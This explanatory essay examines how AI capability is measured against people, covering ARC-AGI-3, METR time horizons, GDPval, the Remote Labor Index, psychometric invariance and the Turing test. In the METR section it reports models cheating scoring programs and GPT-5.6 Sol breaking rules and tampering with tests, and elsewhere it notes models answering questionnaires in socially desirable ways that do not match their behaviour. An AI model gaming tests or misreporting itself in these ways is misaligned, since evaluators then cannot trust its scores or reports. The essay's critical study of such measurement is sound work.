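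The Provider Adapter is probably the fairer condition for comparing AI systems with people, because human participants remembered what they had been thinking. The Standard harness is safer for comparing developers. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. The news site admits it made the same mistake.

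Giving Astra the adapter's memory can't explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% under the Standard harness. The improvement is just as clear when both models keep their reasoning, with Sol scoring 38.3% on the easier public environments and Astra 99.9% on private ones. Better memory explains much of the difference between Astra's two scores, but most of the progress since spring 2026 came from better models.

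### Training for the format

A model can improve at ARC-AGI without becoming a better learner if its developer trains it on enough similar tasks. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a simple way to do this for grid puzzles. The developer has a model invent and solve puzzles, checks the answers automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats this millions of times. The model then starts each test with more of the solution already learned. In Chollet's formula, this raises P and lowers the efficiency behind a given score, but the benchmark reports only the score.

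The foundation thinks this happened with the first two versions, deliberately or not. Its evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The test prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor this code, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". This is good evidence that its training data contained ARC-AGI material, but not that it had seen the private test puzzles. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, so the material could have come from an ordinary copy of the web.

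The competitions show how well a system can do when it is built specially for these puzzles. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard after training from scratch. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program without a neural network that scores 13.33% on the ARC-AGI-2 public puzzles. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers. Neither system could hold a conversation or do someone's accounts, so a moderate score on these puzzles doesn't require general intelligence.

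ARC-AGI-3 has better protection. ARC Prize made the private games deliberately different from the public ones and doesn't report official scores on the public set. The two sets do seem to differ, because an entrant in the 2026 competition told ARC Prize that results on the public games were an unreliable guide to the leaderboard. But keeping games private also makes the official scores hard to check. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that learns such games by writing programs, had to use the 25 public games because ARC Prize doesn't release the others for general academic use.

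Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra practised on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. A developer could generate such games in large numbers, and the best competition entry scored 72.56% with a system built for the purpose. The main evidence against practice as the explanation is success in other games. OpenAI points to GPT-5.6 Sol beating a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. However, the game is a sequel, so the model could have known the original well. A stronger test would use an unfamiliar format that developers didn't know about in advance, and score the models before anyone could train for it.

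### How close Astra comes to human learning

Before the release, ARC Prize expected models to need many more actions than people, even in environments the models could solve. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person. In small games like these, models no longer measurably trail people in learning from interaction.

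The model still uses far more of other resources. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 environments, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. If efficiency included money, people would be well ahead, at least at 2026 prices.

The result also covers only learning within a single game. Neither harness tests whether Astra could retain the rules for a week, as a person who solves cd82 probably could.

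ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because ARC-AGI-3 has a narrow format and its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. When ARC Prize released the benchmark, it said a perfect score wouldn't prove anyone had built AGI. Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

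This position is consistent, but under it a low score counts as evidence of a gap, while a high score mostly shows that the gap is somewhere else. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### How much data learning takes

Astra learned a new game from fewer moves than a person, but only after training on an enormous amount of data. The difference in data between AI systems and people is clearest for language. Children need fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023). Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

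The comparison isn't quite fair to the model, because it learned dozens of languages and the contents of a large library, which no child does. Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, has argued that a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. But children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so extra visual data can't be the main reason that children need so few words.

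Part of the difference comes from how developers choose to train models. Warstadt and colleagues invited teams to train models on no more than 100 million words. On tests of grammar and basic understanding, the best entries beat some models trained on trillions of words. They usually went through the same text many times, and they were much less capable than a modern assistant. Still, the result suggests that a machine can learn a language's grammar without trillions of words.

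The gap in learning efficiency between people and AI systems can close quickly, as it did in Atari games. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) compared a person who had practised for about two hours with a system that had played each game for about 924 hours. In the game Frostbite, the system still played far worse than the person. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye and colleagues, 2021) reported a system that reached 109% of the human score on the median game after two hours of play. This system learned a model of each game and used it to plan, which let it learn more from each move.

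The amount of training data is also a poor substitute for the terms in Chollet's formula. P measures only what a system already knows about the solution to the task, so for a game like cd82, a thousand practice games with rotating containers would add far more to P than a trillion words of news and recipes. Astra's efficiency in Chollet's sense therefore depends less on the size of its training data than on how many similar games the data contained, and OpenAI hasn't published that number.

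## How does the work it can finish compare with a professional's?

Paid work can take a person days, while ARC-AGI-3's games take minutes. The best-known way to compare a system's work with a professional's is the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced it in March 2025. The paper reported a horizon of about 110 minutes at 50% success for OpenAI's o3 and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

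### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The shortest take a person a few seconds. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes a task at the other end of the range, which took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. The test-taker follows 3,000 words of instructions to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice.

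According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if two people succeeded in one hour and four hours, the human time would be two hours.

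Next, METR runs the model six times on each task and records how often it succeeds. How long the model takes doesn't matter. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program.

The fourth step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

Here α is higher for a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so each doubling of human time cuts those odds by the same proportion. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

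Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had, for example, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, which METR has since replaced. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) rounds the 50% horizon to 4 hours 50 minutes. The two horizons give the curve a β of about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about a third.

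| Human time | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Opus 4.5's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It would fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and still complete a third of those that take a person two working days. Saying "it can do five-hour tasks" therefore overstates how reliably it completes shorter tasks and understates how often it completes longer ones.

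The 50% in a 50% horizon is also an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could identify the first group in advance could give GPT-5 only those tasks and get a success rate well above 50%.

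The horizon also does not measure how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR excludes long jobs that are really many short ones, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### The latest estimates

By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks, which made the models' horizons hard to estimate. METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails in order to find where its success rate falls to 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those are more often guesses than the times for shorter tasks.

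In May 2026, METR added an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

METR's June estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model broke the rules. The estimate is lowest when those runs count as failures and highest when they count as successes. The lowest figure is arguably the best measure of completed work, since an employer wouldn't pay a programmer for tampering with the tests. But the model might have been able to do the same tasks without cheating, so 11.3 hours could understate its ability. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

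Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

In November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse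 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

Marcus calls the premise of the time horizon flawed because it describes a task's difficulty by how long an expert needs. That time may not reflect how hard the task is for a computer. A computer can copy out a telephone directory in an instant, though it would take a person days. A person can tell at a glance whether a stranger is annoyed, which may be hard for a computer.

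Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, turn this worry into something that can be checked. They are statisticians at Berkeley, and they reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Their checklist for a valid time horizon has five questions:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that people want to know about?
2. Can one number for each task's difficulty and one for each system's capability explain the results well?
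3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and has someone measured it well?
4. Does human time predict which tasks AI systems will fail?
5. Does the same increase in human time always bring the same increase in difficulty?

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the answer to the first three questions is yes and test the other two. They estimate each task's difficulty from which systems succeeded at it, then compare that with how long the task takes a human. Overall, difficulty and human time agree well, so Marcus's objection mostly fails on METR's software tasks. But difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes. A system that can do three-minute tasks can nearly do 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it is a much bigger improvement. Equal steps on METR's chart are therefore not always equal gains, a problem that also affects capability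 indices.

They also replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a curve that can bend, which better predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting. The correction changes the estimates most for systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4, and hardly changes them for the strongest systems.

One of their results suggests that METR's chart would be useful even if its units were wrong. They plotted each system's estimated capability without converting it into hours, and once they rescaled the values, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons. The chart may be tracking a general ability at software tasks, and the doubtful part may be the conversion into human hours. That conversion will get more doubtful for longer tasks, because the relationship between time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond the current limit of about 30 hours.

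Outside software, the time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian point to two cases. METR's own researchers found a low correlation between human time and AI success at understanding videos, perhaps because a person's time depends on the length of the video, however easy the question is. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. AI systems may still be good at those tasks, but hours are the wrong unit for describing how good they are. METR has found that horizons also grow exponentially in several other fields, but their lengths differ greatly, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

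### Errors in the human times

The horizon also depends on little human data. Nguyen and Fithian say that about four people typically attempted each task, and that for 29% of the tasks an expert's estimate replaces a measured time. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human sample is very small and biased towards the researchers' peers, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

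*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these weaknesses matter. METR treats each human time as exact and ignores failed attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people never finish is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

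The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all the tasks look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, so the doubling time stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would make the estimated doubling time wrong. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, for example, the times for those tasks would be too short by more than the others. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule this out without more data from METR.

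Witkin is therefore right to distrust the exact number of hours but goes too far in dismissing the trend. The human times are good enough to show that models have improved enormously at these tasks, but not to tell a 10-hour horizon from a 20-hour one.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

METR's professionals are as new to the project as the model is, and METR compares them with a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often be much faster, up to ten times faster according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. So a system with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

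The tasks are also less messy than most jobs. Using METR's own list, Witkin points out that none involves working with other people or AI systems, and few have penalties for mistakes or limits on resources. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change halfway, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

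Figures from inside AI companies show how large the difference can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents (models that use tools to carry out a task) completed real research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success varied with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, and notes that seemingly finished work sometimes needed substantial correction.

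Naam uses such data to argue that forecasters have been badly misled. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Estimates that convert capability indices into METR horizons give roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that the real horizon is growing much more slowly than forecast.

His conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 80%. A rough check is to draw METR's kind of curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, placing the tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. But the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, which is a doubling every five months. The agents improved a lot at longer tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. (The 80% figures are the shakier ones,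 since they lie far below the shortest tasks in the calculation.)

Part of the gap between real work and the benchmark also comes from how task times are estimated. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a task estimated at one hour might take METR's newcomers several. Even a tenfold difference in speed, though, wouldn't fully explain a 33-fold or 41-fold gap. The messiness of real work probably accounts for some of the rest. Researchers also sometimes give agents impossible requests, though Naam tried to allow for this.

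### GDPval

Software and AI research are unusual kinds of work, and two other measures cover a wider range. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, measures whether experts prefer a model's work to a professional's.

The researchers started with nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each, they chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks drawn from their own work. Each task asks for a finished product, such as a legal brief, a care plan or a spreadsheet, and often includes reference files. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

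An expert from the same occupation grades each task by comparing the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and rating the model's as better, as good or worse. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. At launch in autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

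A score of 50% doesn't quite mean that a model is level with professionals, because ties count in its favour. If the two were equally good and a fifth of comparisons ended in a tie, the model would win 40% and lose 40%, for a score of 60%. The judgments are also noisy, since two experts who graded the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time.

Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists an internal second version of the test among the benchmarks OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Scores on that version can't extend the series above, and outsiders can't easily check an internal test.

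### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 whole freelance projects. They cover 23 categories of work from the freelancing site Upwork, including architecture, animation, audio production, game development and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the files the freelancer received, and the finished work. The projects took an average of 29 hours and cost an average of about $630, but a few large ones raise these averages. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200. The researchers left out projects that required talking to the client or working in a team.

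Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as a replacement. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%.

Most failures were obvious. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of cases, incomplete work in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%, with some projects failing for more than one reason. Examples included videos that stopped far too early and a house whose appearance changed from one picture to the next. The evaluators agreed with one another about 94% of the time, much more often than for GDPval, but agreement is more likely when nearly every project fails.

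### Why the two measures disagree

GPT-5 took both tests in 2025. It matched or beat professionals in 38.8% of comparisons on GDPval and completed 1.7% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare AI with skilled people on paid computer work, so a difference this large needs explaining. (These are scores for an old model and say little about how far apart the two measures are today.)

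AI systems do better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index partly because the two test different kinds of work. GDPval relies heavily on documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit a model trained mostly on text. Many Remote Labor Index projects require looking at or listening to the result and fixing it. For example, a model can't correct its drawing if it can't see that a chair is floating above the floor.

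Project size also matters, because a client usually accepts or rejects a project as a whole. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of doing each part of a project acceptably, and the chances are independent. It would complete 80% of one-part projects, 33% of five-part projects and 11% of ten-part projects. The same model could therefore look close to human on a test of small projects and far behind on a test of large ones.

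By the same arithmetic, a low automation rate can rise quickly. If the chance of completing each part went from 80% to 95%, the completion rate for ten-part projects would go from 11% to 60%. A system that scores 2.5% can't yet replace freelancers, but the score doesn't measure how close it is to doing so.

Both tests compare the system with a different specialist for each task, so neither score describes its distance from any one person.

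### Completing work and having general intelligence

Completing work is neither sufficient nor necessary for general intelligence. A payroll program does work that once took rooms full of clerks, yet nobody considers it intelligent. A bright graduate who has never opened an animation program has general intelligence but would fail most of the Remote Labor Index. Completed work is better evidence of general intelligence when it is more varied and less like anything the system has practised.

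METR's original tasks are weak in this respect because a program has to be able to score them. Newsroom America explains that developers have made the fastest progress in coding and mathematics because they can check answers there automatically and train models on the results. Tests with automatic scoring therefore tend to use the kind of task that models have practised most. METR's November results showed good coding but poor judgment, as one would expect if this choice of tasks had made models look more generally capable than they are.

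Writing the instructions is part of the work too. In the payments task, someone had already decided what the code should do in every awkward case and written 3,000 words of instructions. Following them shows that a model can carry out a difficult plan, but not that it could have found out what the company needed.

Time horizons also don't measure how well a system learns on the job. METR's tests give neither people nor models any background, which is fair but removes one of the main advantages of an experienced employee, who has spent months learning how the company works. Long-term memory storage is the ability for which GPT-5 scored zero in the Hendrycks battery. A system with the same weakness could still have a very long time horizon, because each task starts afresh and the instructions contain everything the system needs.

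Choosing tasks by their economic value adds its own bias. GDPval picks occupations by total wages, so it includes many tasks for lawyers but none that test skills nearly everyone has and nobody pays for, such as remembering who said what at dinner. Wages also change for reasons unrelated to intelligence. If AI made legal work cheap, lawyers' total wages might fall enough for a new edition of the test to leave them out, and an unchanged model that was good at law would then score lower.

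Defenders of these measures can reply that useful work is the better target. Most people who ask how close AI is to human level want to know how it will affect jobs, science or safety, and for those purposes it matters little whether a system remembers as people do or keeps good notes. Professional work also requires using several abilities together. Someone who spends three days tracking down a fault in a large program has to plan, remember what has already failed and notice mistakes, and testing each ability separately might not reveal that a system can't combine them. Cotra considers human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive, and most readers learn more from "a task that takes an expert a day" than from 57% or 166 index points.

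This is a good argument for using measures of work to forecast the effects of AI. It is a weaker argument for using them to measure general intelligence, because a long horizon in one field is little evidence of ability in others. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticized readers on these grounds in 2025 for taking METR's trend as proof that AI would replace most workers within five years.

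A test of work could come closer to measuring general intelligence if it resembled a job more than a series of assignments. An evaluator might give a system an unfamiliar role for three months, with vague requests and colleagues who change their minds, and compare its third month with its first. A competent new employee would need far less explanation by the third month. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't detect this improvement, because the system starts each task without any experience from the earlier ones.

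## Does a test made for people measure the same thing in a machine?

A psychologist can use a memory test to learn about a person's memory because earlier research established how people's scores relate to it. Comparing a person's score with a language model's assumes that the same relation holds for the model. A client can judge a finished spreadsheet without a similar assumption, because the client doesn't need to know how it was made.

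### Measurement invariance

A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if it relates to the same ability in the same way in both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, use a formal definition from 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the ability, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. If the equation holds, two test-takers with the same ability can expect the same scores whichever group they belong to.

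Digit span, a test of short-term memory, shows how a test made for people can fail to measure the same thing in a machine. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) report in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* that people can repeat about seven digits in order and about five in reverse. They gave the same test to six open-weight models from 2024. All six repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, and most could reverse 11 to 20 digits. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that the models have at least seven times a person's short-term memory.

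As in Hou and colleagues' digit-span tests, though, the models could copy the digits from their input. Sühr and colleagues write a simple version of the relation between score and ability as

X = α + λξ + ε

where α is the score of a test-taker with none of the ability, λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and ε is noise. For people, α might be about 0 and λ about 1, so that room for two more digits in memory adds two to the score. For a model that copies, λ would be close to zero and α as large as the longest list it can copy.

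If λ were the same in both groups and only α differed, researchers could still compare improvements, because two extra points would represent the same gain in ability in each group. This weaker condition is called *metric invariance*, and a model that copies does not meet even this condition.

A better test of whether a model can hold something in mind would keep that information out of the input. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked whether the number was a particular one. They ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers. If a model picks a number and answers honestly, its ten rates of answering "yes" should add to 1. For most models the total was close to zero, because they almost always answered "no". One version of GPT-4o had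 a total of 1.085, but its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, so it probably wasn't picking a number either.

In a second game, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about properties such as its size and weight. It avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues blame the lack of a stable hidden choice, but the model still succeeded in only 27.5% of games when they reminded it of its object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, so something else was also going wrong. A newer system that keeps private notes could write its number down, which would solve the task without showing whether it had anything like a person's working memory.

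### The objection to human tests

Critics of the AGI score in "A Definition of AGI" object that passing a human test doesn't show that a machine has the ability the test indicates in people. Their argument can be set out in three steps:

1. Among people, a pass is good evidence of an ability, because people without the ability nearly always fail.
2. A machine without the ability may still pass, by copying from its input, recalling similar items or using some other method that people can't.
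3. A machine's pass is therefore weak evidence of the ability until someone has ruled these methods out.

Digit span shows that the second premise is sometimes true, but it is more plausible for some tests than others. A system that reliably solves new calculus problems can do calculus, whatever method it uses. The objection is strongest when a short test is used to measure something much broader, such as shape puzzles for reasoning in general.

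Some critics add that GPT-4 scored above 100 on an IQ test in 2023. They argue that if human tests worked on machines, GPT-4 would already have had an average person's general intelligence, which hardly anyone believes. This is a good objection to relying on an IQ test alone, but a weaker one to the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-4 scored only 27% on that battery, partly because it also tests abilities that the designers of IQ tests assume people have, such as remembering yesterday.

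### Human tests that fail on models

The clearest failures of invariance come from personality and attitude questionnaires. These usually include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, so their average answers to the two kinds of statement are negatively correlated. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues that compared people with 56 models on 29 questionnaires. The correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models. Habits of answering, such as agreeing with everything, accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation among people and 81% to 90% among models.

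A model with such a habit can still get an average close to a human's. Suppose it answers 4 out of 5 to every statement. The scorer reverses half the answers, turning 4 into 2, so the average is 3. Sühr and colleagues note that human averages on one such test range from 2.89 to 3.66.

The scores are also a poor guide to how models behave. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match the models' behaviour on practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it. Models' answers may also be biased towards what is socially desirable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a finding that answers shift in that direction by up to 1.2 standard deviations as models see more of the questionnaire.

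These results don't carry over directly to tests of ability, which have right answers, so a test-taker can't pass by agreeing with everything. Strict invariance is also a demanding standard, and *GYROval* points out that human surveys often fail it when researchers compare different cultures.

Ability tests can also make models look worse than they are. Gong and colleagues concluded in 2024 that GPT-3.5 had a working-memory capacity of about three, much like a person's, because it did badly on 2-back and 3-back tasks. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that weak models made errors consistent with doing the wrong task, such as comparing each letter with the previous one when the instructions called for the one two places back. GPT-3.5 tended to start correctly and drift into a different task as its errors built up. Its low score therefore measured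 how well it followed the instructions at least as much as how much it could remember.

The flanker task has a similar problem. The test-taker must respond to the middle letter in a string such as BBCBB and ignore the rest. De Langis and colleagues report accuracy of 93% to 96% for people on the hard strings and about 40% to 60% for their six models. The models may have been bad at ignoring distractions, or they may have been bad at finding the middle of a string, which people do at a glance.

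### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine, then say which was the person. He argued that if judges can't tell, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. This test seems to avoid the problem of invariance, because the judge can ask about anything and compares the two directly.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 Turing test games with undergraduates and online workers. In each game, a judge had five minutes to talk to a person and an AI system at the same time, then picked which one was human. The study measured the share of games in which the judge picked the AI system.

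| System | Told to adopt a persona | Told only to seem human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | – | 23% |

When GPT-4.5 adopted the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, writes very short messages and doesn't know much, it seemed human more often than the actual humans did. The persona doubled how often the model seemed human without making it any more intelligent, so that rate can't be a measure of intelligence.

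The judges weren't really testing intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the most reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems. Simple tricks could explain a pass, because the real person competing against the machine isn't necessarily using any. Jones and Bergen disagree, arguing that the machine has to seem more human than that person.

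Results also depend on the set-up. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) removed the time limit, and only one of 37 judges mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They suspect that models passed earlier tests because the games were short. But they also describe a 15-minute version of Jones and Bergen's experiment, in which judges identified the human in only 41% of games against GPT-5 with a persona, so time pressure can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is also a much older model than GPT-5, which may partly explain the different results.

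Answers from people and machines can differ even when judges struggle to tell them apart. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from people and models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony and misunderstanding. More than 3,800 people then tried to tell the answers apart. When they had to pick the human answer from a pair, their sensitivity (d′) was 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. But a simple statistical model could separate GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, using features such as punctuation, typing errors and repetition. GPT-5 was also much better than people at telling the answers apart, with a d′ of about 2.

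Differences in punctuation don't show that GPT-5 understands stories less well than people do. The experiment therefore undermines the Turing test, since a machine can pass while still differing measurably from people, or fail for making too few typing errors.

### Potemkin understanding

An exam can ask only a few questions about each concept. That is enough to test people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and a good examiner knows which questions reveal those misunderstandings. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) argues that such an exam is valid for language models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

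In an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Someone who can explain this can nearly always supply a missing rhyme. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, then suggested a word that didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, an appearance of understanding that fails in ways a person's understanding wouldn't.

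"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples of the concept, write new ones and edit existing ones. On a scale where 0 means no errors and 1 means no better than guessing, the average failure rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

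This is direct evidence for the second premise of the objection, because the definition questions gave the wrong impression of what the models could do. But people also recite definitions that they can't apply. To know how much worse the models are, we would need the failure rate among people who gave correct definitions. The models are also old, so their failure rates shouldn't be applied to current ones.

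### Contamination and faulty items

Even a test of exactly the right ability can mismeasure the gap between an AI system and people if some of its items are faulty. Take a hypothetical 100-item test in which the faulty items are as hard as the rest. If the AI system can solve 60% of the problems and people can solve 90%, the true gap is 30 percentage points.

| Fault | AI's score | People's score | Gap | AI's distance from 100 |
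|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 90 | 30 | 40 |
| The AI has memorised 20 answers | 68 | 90 | 22 | 32 |
| 20 items reject every right answer | 48 | 72 | 24 | 52 |

Contamination makes the AI look closer to people. Broken questions make it look further from a perfect score, but if people take the same faulty test, their scores fall too, and the gap between them and the AI shrinks. Someone who compares the AI's score with 100, as many charts do, will therefore overestimate how far it falls short of people.

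An AI system can pass some flawed test tasks by doing nothing. Caban cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, an agent that took no action passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks, presumably because the correct response to an impossible request is to leave the booking unchanged.

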